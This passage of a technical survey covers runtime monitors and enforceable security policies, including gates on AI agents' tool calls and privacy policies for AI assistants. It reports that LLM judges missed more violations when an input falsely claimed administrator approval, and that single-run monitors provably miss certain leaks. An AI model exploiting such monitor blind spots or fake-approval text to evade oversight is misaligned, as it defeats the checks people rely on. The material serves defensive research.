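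Suppose the agent uses the shell tool to run `./publish.sh`, a script that uploads an unchanged copy of the file. The monitor checks the command before it runs, but can detect the upload only from the tool's result.

| Event | Can the monitor prevent it? | Does the trace comply so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Call the shell tool with `./publish.sh` | Yes | Yes |
| The script uploads the copy | No | No |

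The shortest bad prefix ends with the upload. A monitor at this point can observe the upload but not stop it, so it cannot enforce the rule exactly. Blocking every script would be sound, but it would also stop scripts that upload nothing. Reading the script first helps in simple cases, but no algorithm can predict for every script whether it will upload the file. If the monitor also intercepts outgoing network connections and can tell which file each one carries, it can stop the upload.

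## What does a monitor gain by holding back, inserting or changing actions?

A monitor that can only stop the run cannot guarantee that service follows a payment, or that every payment eventually gets a confirmation. A monitor that can also hold back actions could keep the payment until the confirmation arrives and then release both. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) introduced a model of such monitors. The model first covered only targets that always terminate, and Ligatti and colleagues extended it in 2005 to targets that may run forever.

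### Edit automata

A security automaton accepts or rejects a trace, whereas an *edit automaton* transforms it. Its input is the sequence of actions that the target attempts, and its output is the sequence of actions that take effect. It has three parts:

- a finite or countably infinite set Q of states,
- an initial state q₀ in Q,
- a computable transition function δ, which takes the current state and the target's next action and gives a new state together with either one action or nothing.

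If δ gives an action, the automaton *inserts* that action into the output and reads the target's own action again at the next step. If δ gives nothing, the automaton *suppresses* the target's action, removing it from the input without letting it take effect.

The automaton builds its other interventions from insertion and suppression. To allow an action, it inserts a copy and then suppresses the original. To replace an action, it inserts a different one and suppresses the original. To end a run, it suppresses every action from then on. To delay an action, it suppresses the action, remembers it in its state and inserts it later.

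Ligatti and colleagues again require the monitor to be sound and transparent, so its output must always comply and must equal the input whenever the input complies. This definition does not specify when the actions take effect, and edit automata get their additional power from being able to delay them. Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, recall from the earlier work that if each action of a compliant run had to take effect as soon as the target attempted it, edit automata would be no more powerful than monitors that can only stop the run.

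### Infinite renewal properties

The policies that a monitor can enforce by delaying actions have a simple description. A trace property p is an *infinite renewal property* if, for every infinite trace t,

p(t) is true exactly when p(t′) is true for infinitely many finite prefixes t′ of t.

The definition places no condition on finite traces.

The policy "every `pay` has a later `confirm`" lets one `confirm` cover all the payments before it. A finite trace complies if it contains no `pay` after its last `confirm`. If a compliant infinite trace contains infinitely many payments, it also contains infinitely many confirmations, each of which completes a compliant prefix. If its payments stop, every prefix that includes the last payment's confirmation complies. Either way, infinitely many prefixes comply. If an infinite trace violates the policy, some `pay` never gets a `confirm`, and no prefix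 containing that `pay` complies, so only finitely many prefixes comply. The policy is therefore an infinite renewal property but not a safety property.

Every safety property is also an infinite renewal property, because all prefixes of a compliant trace comply, while a violating trace has a bad prefix and every longer prefix also violates the property. Most of the other policies below come from Ligatti and colleagues.

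| Policy | Infinite renewal property? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No send after a file read | Yes | It is a safety property |
| A run that does anything eventually performs an audit | Yes | Every prefix complies once the audit has happened |
| Users may collect credentials but must then log in, and never as root | Yes | Each login completes a compliant prefix |
| The run eventually halts | No | An endless run violates the policy, but all its finite prefixes comply |
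| The run never halts | No | An endless run complies, but none of its finite prefixes do |
| The target eventually closes every resource it opens | No | An endless run can comply and still have something open at all times |

The last row describes a run such as "open 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, close 3" and so on. The target eventually closes every resource, but after the first step it always has at least one open. Payments would have the same problem if each confirmation had to match a particular payment. In the run "pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2" and so on, every payment is eventually confirmed, but at least one is always unconfirmed. The payment policy is an infinite renewal property only because a single `confirm` covers all earlier payments.

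If every run of the system is finite, the definition imposes no condition, so every trace property qualifies. Noninterference still does not qualify, because it is not a trace property.

### The theorem and its construction

Ligatti and colleagues prove that some edit automaton enforces p if

- p is an infinite renewal property,
- the empty trace complies, and
- an algorithm can decide p(t) for every finite trace t.

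The proof constructs the automaton. Its state records everything the target has attempted so far and a buffer of actions that have not yet taken effect. For each new action, the automaton does the following:

1. It adds the action to the buffer.
2. It checks whether the whole sequence of attempted actions complies.
3. If the sequence complies, it outputs the buffer in order and empties it. Otherwise it outputs nothing.

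While the monitor holds back actions, the target continues as if they had succeeded. Databases use the same technique when they record a transaction's changes separately and apply them only once the transaction is complete.

Here is the automaton for the payment policy on a short trace.

| Attempted action | Does the sequence comply? | Output | Buffer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | No | nothing | pay |
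| browse | No | nothing | pay, browse |
| confirm | Yes | pay, browse, confirm | empty |
| pay | No | nothing | pay |
| browse | No | nothing | pay, browse |

If the target halts here, the output is "pay, browse, confirm", which complies, and the second payment never takes effect. If the target confirms later, the automaton releases the second payment.

The automaton delays `browse` even though browsing is harmless. Releasing it immediately would put it before the payment and reorder the compliant input "pay, browse, confirm".

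The construction works because the output is always the longest compliant prefix of what the target has attempted. Such a prefix exists because the empty trace complies. If the target attempts a finite compliant trace, the output is the whole trace. If it attempts an infinite compliant trace, there are infinitely many compliant prefixes, so the buffer empties infinitely often and every action eventually takes effect. If it attempts an infinite trace that violates the policy, there are only finitely many compliant prefixes, and the output stops at the longest one.

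The same construction fails for policies that are not infinite renewal properties. Under the policy "the target eventually closes every resource", the buffer might never empty, even when the run complies. Under "the run eventually halts", the automaton would release every action of an endless run.

Edit automata can enforce infinite renewal properties and, with one exception, no others. The exception arises when, after some prefix, only one compliant continuation remains and the automaton can compute it. Suppose a policy allows only the empty trace and an endless series of heartbeat signals. After the first heartbeat, the automaton can ignore the target and insert the remaining heartbeats itself. With this exception, the theorem's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

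Ligatti and colleagues show that, under the same definition of enforcement, monitors that can only stop the run enforce exactly the safety properties that satisfy the other two conditions. In their model, the monitor can prevent every action it observes, and stopping a run adds no event to the trace, so the exceptions that Basin, Hamlen and their colleagues studied do not arise.

### What happens after a violation

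Soundness requires the monitor's output to comply with the policy when the target violates it, but does not determine which compliant output the monitor should produce. Bielova and Massacci noticed this gap when they tried and failed, as an exercise, to apply the theorem in the journal version of *Edit Automata* to that paper's running example.

In the example, a customer at a market takes n apples, written take(n), and pays for them, written pay(n), in either order. The customer gets a warning for taking apples and not paying immediately. The original paper drew an edit automaton for this policy but stated the policy only in English. Bielova and Massacci wrote down what they thought the output should be, built the automaton from the theorem and compared the results.

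| Attempted actions | Expected output | Hand-written automaton | Constructed automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay(1), take(1) | pay(1), take(1) | take(1), pay(1) | pay(1), take(1) |
| take(1), pay(2), take(2) | pay(2), take(2) | warn | nothing |
| take(1), browse, pay(2), take(2) | warn, browse, pay(2), take(2) | warn, take(2), pay(2) | nothing |

The difference in the first row is harmless because the example treats the two orderings as equivalent. In the other rows, the customer fails to pay for one apple and then properly buys two. The constructed automaton blocks the second purchase too, because no continuation can make the whole sequence compliant and the buffer never empties again. It also cannot issue a warning, because it inserts only actions that the target has already attempted.

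Bielova and Massacci prove that the theorem always produces automata of this kind, which output only the longest compliant prefix. They call this way of fixing a bad trace "amputation". After an irreparable violation, the constructed automaton therefore does no more than a monitor that stops the run. Unlike that monitor, it can wait to find out whether an incomplete transaction will become compliant.

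A developer who writes an edit automaton by hand can choose a better response to violations, but the theorem does not prove that the resulting automaton enforces the policy. Bielova and Massacci partly address this with an algorithm that turns a policy, written as a finite state machine with accepting states, into an automaton with a queue for delayed actions. The automaton releases the queue whenever the machine reaches an accepting state. This replaces the infinitely many states of the original construction with a finite description, although the queue can still grow without limit. They left open how to specify the right repair for a bad trace.

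### When the target needs a result

The construction also assumes that the target can continue while its actions are in the buffer. In slides on monitors that handle results, Ligatti and Reddy give a two-line counterexample, a program that reads an input and prints it:

`x = input(); output(x)`

If the monitor delays the first action, x has no value, so the program cannot attempt the second. Edit automata cannot represent this program because their actions return no results. Ligatti and Reddy call arbitrary postponement "normally unrealistic".

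The payment policy has the same problem if `pay` returns a transaction number that `confirm` requires. The monitor holds back `pay` until the agent calls `confirm`, but the agent can't call `confirm` until it has the number. The monitor could make up a number, but the agent would then confirm a transaction that doesn't exist.

Ligatti and colleagues had already acknowledged several limits of this kind. A monitor cannot simulate sending an email, see what the target does with the reply, and only then decide whether to send the email. Delaying some actions changes their effect, and a monitor cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have. Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, include such limits in the theory by ordering actions according to how much control the monitor has over them.

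The *mandatory results automaton* of Ligatti and Reddy must respond to each event, either an action from the target or a result from the system, before it sees the next one. Its transition function maps the current state and the incoming event to a new state and one outgoing event. For example, when a target tries to shut down the computer, the automaton can ask the user for confirmation instead. If the user agrees, the automaton performs the shutdown; otherwise it returns an empty result to the target. It can also pass on a request to list files, then remove the hidden ones from the result before the target sees it.

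This kind of monitor is weaker than an edit automaton because it cannot look ahead at what the target will do next, but it is stronger than a monitor that can only stop the run. Reddy shows that it can enforce every safety policy and some nontrivial liveness policies. The file-listing example suggests why. Its policy treats the target's request and the monitor's response as separate events, and requires the monitor to pass the request on. A trace that ends with the request violates the policy, but the trace complies once the monitor passes the request on, so the policy is not a safety property. The monitor can still enforce it because the monitor performs the missing event itself.

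### Gates on an agent's tool calls

Tool calls often combine both difficulties, since the agent waits for a result and the effect may be irreversible. Ray therefore studies monitors that decide on each call immediately, which he calls *gates*. A gate receives

- the history of calls that have taken effect,
- the call that the agent proposes, and
- the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as "does this email contain personal data?"

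The monitor then allows the call, blocks it or substitutes another. In the first part of the theory, the answers to the monitor's questions are always correct, and Ray calls these questions *oracle predicates*.

The gate tracks the policy with a *register automaton*, a machine with finitely many control states, a limited number of registers for data such as a user's name, and counters that it can keep separately for each recipient. Suppose an assistant may transfer at most $100 a day to any one recipient, and it proposes transfers of $60, $50 and $40 to Ann on the same day. The gate allows the first and sets Ann's counter to 60. It blocks the second, which would bring the total to $110, and leaves the counter at 60 because no money has moved. It allows the third, which brings the total to $100.

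Ray's Theorem 1 states that, for a fixed set of oracle predicates, a deterministic gate can enforce a non-empty policy if and only if

- the policy is a safety property, and
- a register automaton using those predicates can recognize the finite traces that contain no bad prefix.

Transparency is stricter here than for edit automata. On a compliant run, the calls that have taken effect must match the proposed calls after every step, so the gate cannot withhold a call and release it later.

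If a policy meets both conditions, the gate runs the automaton and blocks each call that would complete a bad prefix. For the converse, suppose a gate enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace x violates the policy even though each of its finite prefixes has a compliant continuation. If the agent proposes the actions of x one at a time, the gate has the same information at each step as in a run that goes on to comply, so transparency requires it to allow the action. The gate therefore allows all of x, which contradicts soundness.

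This argument also applies to gates that make random decisions. Substitution does not enlarge the class of enforceable policies either, because a transparent gate may not replace anything in a compliant run. It can still make a gate more useful in practice if a call that the gate would otherwise block has a safe alternative.

An edit automaton can enforce the payment policy, but a transparent gate cannot. When the agent proposes `pay`, the gate has to allow it, since the agent may be about to confirm. If the agent never confirms, the gate cannot reverse the payment. An edit automaton can hold the payment in its buffer until the agent confirms. Ray concludes in Proposition 1 that gates can enforce strictly fewer policies than edit automata, because once an irreversible call has run, there is nothing left to release or discard.

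The comparison depends on how the tools work. If a payment tool can hold a transfer until confirmation arrives, the monitor regains some of the power of an edit automaton. A designer could also combine payment and confirmation into one call, which a gate can allow or block as a whole.

### Checking the rules in advance

Before deploying a set of rules, a designer may want to know whether it can ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this question for all rules that can increase two counters, decrease them and test whether they are zero. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so a designer can write a rule that blocks a call only if a given program halts. Enforcing the rule is still easy, because the gate only has to update the counters at each step.

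The question becomes decidable, using a polynomial amount of memory, for rules whose counters never decrease and are compared only with fixed limits. With a limit of $100, all totals above $100 have the same consequences, so the analysis can treat them as one value. If the rules handle each recipient separately, checking one recipient is enough. Such rules include the daily transfer limit and "send nothing after the user revokes access".

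### When the gate relies on a fallible judge

If the gate relies on a fallible judge, such as a language model that scores each call, Ray's theorem guarantees only that the gate applies the judge's answers correctly. For each tolerated rate of missed violations, the information available to the judge sets a minimum rate of wrongly blocked calls.

Small error rates also add up over a run. If a judge independently misses 5% of violations, an agent that attempts 20 has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through. One of Ray's calibration methods therefore divides the tolerated risk for a whole run by the number of steps.

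Ray tested 23 judges on 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. When the target was to miss at most 5% of violations, calibration made the gate block everything, whichever judge it used, because the data contained too few violations to certify a less strict gate. With a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the legitimate tasks. The test used bare instructions rather than full tool calls with their history, so these rates may not carry over to a deployed gate.

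An attacker can raise the judge's miss rate by changing its input. In this test, adding a short text that claimed an administrator's approval raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges. A certificate based on ordinary data does not cover such attacks. Covering them requires a verified limit on how much an attacker can raise the miss rate, which Ray's experiments do not provide.

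Blocking a call can also change what the agent does next. Over 949 runs, a gate with a small judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the agent's task success rate fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks with and without this gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. Recordings of an agent running without a gate are therefore not enough to predict how safe it will be with one.

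## Why can no monitor of a single run enforce noninterference exactly?

A better judge makes a gate more accurate when a single run contains everything the policy depends on. But noninterference also depends on what the target would have done in other runs. No monitor of a single run can therefore enforce it exactly, regardless of how it can alter the run or how much computing power it has.

### From removed commands to pairs of runs

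Goguen and Meseguer modeled a shared computer as a deterministic state machine. Users enter commands, each command may change the machine's state, and the state determines what each user sees. Let out(u, w) be what user u sees after the command sequence w, and let purge(w) be w without the commands of the high users. In the two-level form that van der Meyden and Zhang (2008), in *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference*, use, the machine satisfies noninterference if

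out(u, w) = out(u, purge(w)) for every low user u and every sequence w.

Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file F that does not exist at first. If the commands that create, write, modify or delete F do not interfere with a user, the system always reports to that user that F does not exist, even after someone else has created it.

For deterministic programs, an equivalent formula compares two runs directly. Write low-in(t) and low-out(t) for the low inputs and low outputs in a trace t. A program with the set of traces S satisfies noninterference if

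for all t and t′ in S, low-in(t) = low-in(t′) implies low-out(t) = low-out(t′).

The two formulas are equivalent. Suppose the purge formula holds and w and w′ contain the same sequence of low commands, v. Removing the high commands from either one leaves v, so a low user sees the same thing after w, v and w′, as the two-run formula requires. Conversely, suppose the two-run formula holds. Users in this model can enter any commands they like, so purge(w) is itself a possible sequence. It has the same low commands as w, so a low user must see the same thing after both, as the purge formula requires.

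In the calendar example, only the secret bit h varies between runs, so the low inputs are always equal. The formula then requires an agent to send the same email in both runs. Agents A and C comply, even though both read the secret. Agent B violates the policy because its email depends on h.

### Why noninterference is not a trace property

McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, proved that a family of confidentiality policies are not trace properties. One of them requires that every legal low behavior be possible together with every legal high behavior. The proof is by contradiction:

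1. Suppose this policy is a trace property with test p.
2. A system that can produce every trace complies, because every combination of high and low behavior is possible. So every trace passes p.
3. Consider a smaller system that copies each high input into the next low output. All its traces pass p, so it should comply too.
4. But this system reveals every high input, so it does not comply.

The calendar assistant provides a small version of this argument. Suppose an agent R ignores h and tosses a coin to choose between m0 and m1, so its email reveals nothing about h. R has four traces, one for each combination of h and email. Removing two of them leaves exactly the traces of agent B, which leaks h.

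McLean credits Jim Gray with first pointing out that restrictions on information flow are not trace properties, although Gray argued it differently. Schneider relies on McLean's proof to conclude that no monitor that works by ending runs can enforce these restrictions exactly.

The proof starts from a system that can produce different low outputs for the same inputs, which a deterministic program cannot do. For deterministic programs, removing traces never creates a leak, because if no two traces in S violate the two-run formula, no two traces in a subset of S do either. Noninterference for deterministic programs therefore needs a different argument, which combines traces from two programs instead of removing traces from one.

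If two programs comply with a trace property, all their traces satisfy it, so any program built from those traces also complies. Agents A and C both comply with noninterference. Agent B does not, although it shares one trace with A (when h = 0) and one with C (when h = 1). Noninterference is therefore not a trace property.

### The proof for monitors

We can use the same three agents to prove directly that no monitor can be both sound and transparent for noninterference. Let M be any monitor whose response depends only on the current run. It may observe the whole run, including the value of h.

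1. Agent A complies, so a transparent monitor leaves its trace "read → 0, send m0" unchanged.
2. Agent C complies, so the monitor also leaves its trace "read → 1, send m1" unchanged.
3. These are the two traces of agent B. Since M responds only to the trace, it leaves B unchanged as well.
4. B's email reveals h, so M is not sound.

A fourth agent, D, leaks in the opposite way from B, sending m1 when h = 0 and m0 when h = 1.

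| Trace | Compliant agent with this trace | Leaking agent with this trace |
|---|---|---|
| read → 0, send m0 | A | B |
| read → 1, send m0 | A | D |
| read → 0, send m1 | C | D |
| read → 1, send m1 | C | B |

Each of the four traces belongs to a compliant agent, so a transparent monitor must leave them all unchanged and therefore stops no leaks in this example.

The additional powers of edit automata do not help. An edit automaton, as Ligatti and colleagues define it, could hold back the email until the run ends and the trace is complete. But the complete trace, "read → 0, send m0", is the same whether A or B produced it. Since the monitor has to release the email for A, it also releases it for B.

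The proof relies on strict transparency, which requires a monitor to leave compliant runs exactly as they are. Khoury and Hallé also study monitors with more freedom to alter valid runs. If the designer regards Tuesday and Wednesday as equally good, a monitor can replace every email with m0, and no agent can then leak h through its choice of day. This doesn't work when the user cares which day the agent offers. Blocking m1 would not work either, because agent B would then send m0 when h = 0 and nothing when h = 1, and an outsider who saw no email could infer the secret.

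More computing power would not help the monitor, because M can already be any function from traces to traces, including one that no algorithm can compute. A monitor with a record of B's earlier runs, which is information from outside the current run, could compare them with the current one. A monitor with access to the agent's code, as in the model of Hamlen and colleagues, could distinguish A from B before either sent anything, at least for agents this simple.

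A monitor that is allowed some errors must trade missed leaks against wrongly stopped compliant runs. Suppose h is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the monitor stops each of the four traces with some fixed probability. The compliant agents A and C together produce the same four traces as the leaking agents B and D, so the monitor stops the same average share of runs in both pairs. If it stops 90% of B's runs, it must stop at least 45% of A's and C's runs on average. In practice, monitors that prevent leaks give up transparency, for example by blocking every email after a private read.

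### Hyperproperties and k-safety

Noninterference still resembles a safety property in one respect, since a finite amount of evidence can prove a violation. The evidence consists of two runs instead of one. Clarkson and Schneider made this precise by generalizing the bad prefix from one finite trace to a finite set of them. A hyperproperty is *k-safety* if, whenever a set of traces S violates it, there is a set of at most k finite traces such that

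- each of them is the beginning of some trace in S, and
- every system that can produce all these beginnings violates the policy.

The second condition means that neither continuing the runs nor adding new ones can repair the violation. With k = 1, the definition describes ordinary safety properties.

For deterministic programs, noninterference is a 2-safety property, meaning that two finite traces are enough to show any violation. For agent B, those traces are "read → 0, send m0" and "read → 1, send m1". Any agent that can produce both sends different emails for different secrets, whatever else it does, but neither trace alone shows a violation.

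Some policies need more than two runs to show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares, all of which are necessary to reconstruct it. The system outputs one share at a time, and the policy forbids it from outputting all k shares across all its runs. If k = 3 and each run outputs one share, two runs cannot reveal the secret, but three can. The policy is therefore 3-safety and not 2-safety. If the policy has to cover secrets with any number of shares, a finite set of runs is still enough to prove each violation, but no fixed k is large enough for every violation.

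Clarkson and Schneider also prove that checking a k-safety policy on a system is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on k copies of the system run side by side. For the calendar assistant, one copy would read h = 0 and the other h = 1, and the combined run would have a bad prefix once the two copies had sent different emails. A monitor of one run has no access to what the other copy sent. With that information it could stop the second email, and mechanisms that run the program more than once obtain it.

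Whether noninterference is 2-safety also depends on how it treats runs that never end. Suppose an agent sends m0 when h = 0 and runs forever without sending anything when h = 1. This is allowed if the policy ignores endless runs, but a *termination-sensitive* version forbids it. No finite set of finite traces can prove that violation, because a run that has been silent so far could still send m0 later. Clarkson and Schneider show that the termination-sensitive version is neither a safety nor a liveness hyperproperty.

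### Targets that make random choices

The two-run formula is too strict for targets that make random choices. Agent R tosses a coin and leaks nothing, but two of its runs can produce different emails, so it violates the formula. Goguen and Meseguer avoided the problem by requiring the machine to be deterministic. Later researchers proposed many definitions for other systems. *A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) expresses several of them in a logic whose formulas begin with "for all runs" or "there is a run".

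*Observational determinism* still compares two runs and requires the system to appear deterministic to a low user. *Generalized noninterference* requires that for all runs t₁ and t₂ there is a run t₃ with the high inputs of t₁ and the low inputs and outputs of t₂, so every low observation must be compatible with every possible secret. *Probabilistic noninterference* also requires the probabilities of low observations to be the same for every secret.

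Suppose an agent Q sends m1 in 10% of its runs when h = 0 and in 90% when h = 1.

| Policy | Requirement for the assistant | A | B | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational determinism | All runs send the same email | complies | violates | violates | violates |
| Generalized noninterference | Any email possible for one value of h is possible for the other | complies | violates | complies | complies |
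| Probabilistic noninterference | Each email has the same probability for both values of h | complies | violates | complies | violates |

Generalized noninterference permits Q because either email can occur with either secret. But an outsider who initially considered both values of h equally likely can be 90% confident that h = 1 after receiving m1.

Definitions also differ in how they treat high users who react to what they see. Under *nondeducibility on inputs*, a low user can never rule out any sequence of high actions. Van der Meyden and Zhang recount that Wittbold and Johnson found a system that satisfies this condition even though a high user can control what the low user sees by following a strategy. Wittbold and Johnson therefore proposed a stronger definition that compares what the low user can see under different strategies. Van der Meyden and Zhang prove that the two definitions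 agree for asynchronous systems, but the definitions differ for synchronous ones such as Wittbold and Johnson's. Clarkson and Schneider note that no definition of an information-flow policy is universally accepted, although every such policy they examined was a hyperproperty and not a trace property.

Under the definitions that require certain runs to exist, a monitor can cause a leak by blocking a run, so blocking more is not always safer. Suppose a monitor watches agent R and stops only the run "read → 1, send m0" before the email goes out. An outsider who receives m0 can now conclude that h = 0. Agent R satisfied generalized noninterference before the monitor intervened, but no longer does. This cannot happen with safety properties because, as Schneider points out, ruling out additional runs never violates one.

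The same problem arises in software development. Programmers often begin with a specification that leaves some choices open and settle them later. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs do not depend on the secret. If a programmer settles the choice by always outputting the secret bit, the program leaks the secret, even though the change only removed possible runs. Koleini and colleagues note that observational determinism is immune to such *refinement attacks*, because removing runs cannot make two of the remaining runs differ.

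A monitor cannot detect a violation of generalized noninterference, no matter how many runs it collects, because the missing runs may still appear later. It cannot confirm compliance either, because a later run may need a counterpart that is missing. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) draws both conclusions for policies that require specific runs to exist. If the target is known to be deterministic, however, two runs with the same low inputs and different low outputs prove a leak.

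### A purpose policy for AI agents

Real assistants usually have permission to reveal something about private data. Pandey and colleagues therefore study a *purpose policy*, a version of noninterference that allows some information out. It has two parameters. The function D gives the part of the private context that the agent's purpose allows it to use, and the function α gives the aspects of a disclosure that matter to the policy. With hi(t) for the private context in a run and obs(t) for what the agent discloses, a set of traces S complies if

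for all t and t′ in S, low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) imply α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

For the scheduling assistant, D contains whether each slot is free or busy, but not why a slot is busy. The function α keeps the slots the agent offers, any reason it attaches, the level of detail and the recipient. The policy therefore lets the agent's offer change when a meeting moves from Monday to Tuesday, but not when an ordinary meeting on Monday becomes a confidential interview. If D reveals nothing and α keeps the entire disclosure, the policy reduces to the two-run formula.

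Choosing D and α can take considerable judgment, and a poor choice makes the policy useless. For example, if α maps all disclosures to the same value, every agent complies. Pandey and colleagues prove that the policy is always 2-safety, and that it is not a trace property exactly when two possible runs agree on the low inputs and on D but differ in α.

Their Theorem 3 states that if a monitor sees only single traces and never raises a false alarm, it detects no violation of the purpose policy. An agent with only one possible trace always complies, because the formula compares that trace only with itself. Flagging the trace would therefore be a false alarm. This holds for every trace, so the monitor never flags anything. The result does not depend on what the monitor observes within the run or how it decides.

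Agents A and C each handle both values of h, just as a real assistant has to handle different calendars, and each still shares a trace with B. They therefore avoid the objection that an agent with only one possible trace is artificial. The theorem does not rule out useful monitors that raise false alarms. Pandey and colleagues list three options for detecting violations: accept false alarms, compare runs during operation, or test the agent offline in situations that differ only in the private context.

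Theorem 4 extends the result to agents that act at random, as language models usually do. The policy now requires the disclosure to be statistically independent of the unauthorized context, given the low inputs and D. The monitor observes the low inputs, the authorized context and the disclosure from one run. Any such observation could have come from either a safe agent or a leaking one, so the monitor is wrong about one of them whether or not it raises an alarm. For example, if the observation is a single email m0, R is a safe agent that could have produced it and B is a leaking one.

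The theorem assumes that the monitor does not observe the unauthorized context, but observing it would not help in the calendar example. Agent R produces all four combinations of h and email with positive probability, so even the complete trace "read → 0, send m0" could come from either R or B.

Comparing runs helps with random agents, but it provides only statistical evidence. Suppose an agent sends m1 with probability 50% when h = 0 and 50.1% when h = 1. Distinguishing this agent from R reliably takes millions of runs, and a smaller difference takes more. *PACE* (2026), on tool-using agents, therefore allows a tolerance δ, so that an observer should not be able to distinguish the agent's outputs beyond δ in two contexts that differ only in the secret. The comparison uses the raw output, so it also covers secrets that the agent encodes, paraphrases or splits across messages. Even with this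 tolerance, a finite sample cannot prove a violation.

### Tests with guardrails, judges and agents

Pandey and colleagues surveyed six guardrails to find out whether any compares runs. Five were research systems, and the sixth was asking a human to approve each tool call. They determined how many of eight classes of authorization failure each one could detect. The classes include acting outside the user's task, sharing more than the user consented to, and letting unauthorized context affect a disclosure.

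| Guardrail | What it observes | Classes covered, out of 8 | Compares runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-tool approval | The current action | 0 | No |
| Task Shield | Each action and the user's task | 1 | No |
| RTBAS | Labels and dependencies of data | 3 | No |
| CaMeL | Data flow, control flow and permissions | 5 | No |
| Fides | Confidentiality and integrity labels | 7 | No |
| SAFEFLOW | Labels and the origin of data | 7 | No |

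All six systems miss violations of the purpose policy that only a comparison of runs reveals. Pandey and colleagues did not run the systems but credited each with the strongest capabilities its published design supports, so an actual implementation might cover fewer of the other classes. All six share this gap because none of them compares runs, and Theorem 3 shows that the gap then follows. The count therefore does not measure how often these systems let a leak through. A guardrail could still block such leaks, but it would also raise false alarms.

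In another test, nine language models judged a scheduling agent's actions. The test used pairs of runs with the same free slots. In one pair, the agent offered slot 10 when the busy slot was an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it was a confidential interview. Each judge evaluated the actions one at a time in ten scenarios, with three repetitions of each.

Eight of the nine judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, never blocked an action in the leaking pairs. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked 3 of 180 actions in those pairs and 1 of 180 in harmless pairs, which is weak evidence that it noticed the leak. All nine blocked an obvious attempt to forward data to an outsider in all 30 trials, so they were not simply permissive. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time. Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30 trials, so a model with the necessary information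 can still miss the leak.

These results illustrate the theorem but do not show how well such a comparison would work in practice. The models received two runs that already matched in everything except the hidden reason, whereas a deployed monitor would first have to obtain such a pair. Pandey and colleagues do not report how often the models flagged harmless pairs when shown both runs. The test covers only ten distinct scenarios, since the repetitions measure how stable the answers are.

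A test with live agents concerned a different kind of failure, in which a series of individually acceptable actions discloses more in total than the user consented to. Qwen3-30B, acting as a calendar agent, failed this way in 22 of 60 runs without a guard. With a guard that compared each action with the agent's declared purpose, it failed in 20 of 60 runs, which is not a significant improvement. A guard that tracked total disclosure prevented all such failures and blocked none of the 60 harmless control runs. A second agent, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

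A limit on total disclosure is a safety property, so the 22 failures are not evidence that agents violate noninterference. They show that a monitor of single runs can enforce a safety property well if it remembers the relevant history.

Pandey and colleagues looked for violations of the purpose policy itself in an offline audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6. They kept the free and busy slots fixed and varied only the hidden reason. An early analysis seemed to find a leak, but the raw outputs showed that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions. The analysis had counted a word that happened to appear in different phrasings, and the policy's α ignores phrasing. After this correction, the audit found no leak in 80 runs, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3.7% on the leak rate per run. The bound applies to one model on one synthetic scheduling task.

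## How can label tracking guarantee noninterference if monitors cannot?

Some monitors have been proven to keep secrets out of low outputs, even though they watch only one run. They use *label tracking*, attaching a high or low label to every value and carrying the labels along as the program uses the values. The impossibility proof rules out only monitors that are both sound and transparent, and a label-tracking monitor is not transparent. It enforces a policy stronger than noninterference, and Schneider points out in a footnote that some policies that imply restrictions on information flow are safety properties.

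For the calendar assistant, "no email after a private read" is one such policy. Before the read, nothing the assistant does can depend on the secret bit h, and after the read it sends no email. The outsider therefore sees the same emails whether h is 0 or 1. But the policy also stops the harmless agents A and C. Label tracking is meant to stop fewer harmless runs by following what the program does with the secret after reading it.

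### Explicit and implicit flows

A secret can reach a low variable in two ways. In the programs below, h is high, and x is low and starts at 0. In an *explicit flow*, the program copies the secret:

```
x := h
send(x)
```

In an *implicit flow*, the program branches on the secret and changes something low in one of the branches:

```
if h = 1 then x := 1
send(x)
```

Both programs send the value of h, but the second never copies it. When h = 0, the outsider learns the secret from an assignment that did not happen. Austin, Knowles and Flanagan note in *Typed Faceted Values for Secure Information Flow in Haskell* (2014) that the "taint" modes of Perl and Ruby protect against explicit flows, and that implicit flows are much harder to handle.

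### A simple monitor with labels

To track labels, a monitor has to observe assignments and branches as well as reads and sends. Russo and Sabelfeld (2010), in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, describe a straightforward design. The monitor keeps a label for each variable and a *branch label* for the code that is currently running. It follows three rules:

- **Branch.** If the condition of an `if` contains a high variable, the branch label is high until the end of that `if`.
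- **Assignment.** After `x := e`, the variable x is high if e contains a high variable or the branch label is high. Otherwise x is low.
- **Output.** The monitor allows `send(e)` only if the branch label and every variable in e are low. Otherwise it stops the run.

The monitor can compute all these labels from the trace so far, so "no send with a high label" is a safety property.

If agent A's program reads h and then runs `send(m0)`, the monitor allows the email because m0 is a constant and the program never branches on h. Agent B runs `if h = 1 then send(m1) else send(m0)`, and the monitor stops it for both values of h.

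The impossibility proof still works with the finer trace, even though A and B no longer share a trace. It uses two other harmless agents that both branch on h. One sends m0 in both branches, and the other sends m1 in both. Each shares a trace with B, so a transparent monitor that allows them must also allow B, but the label monitor stops all three.

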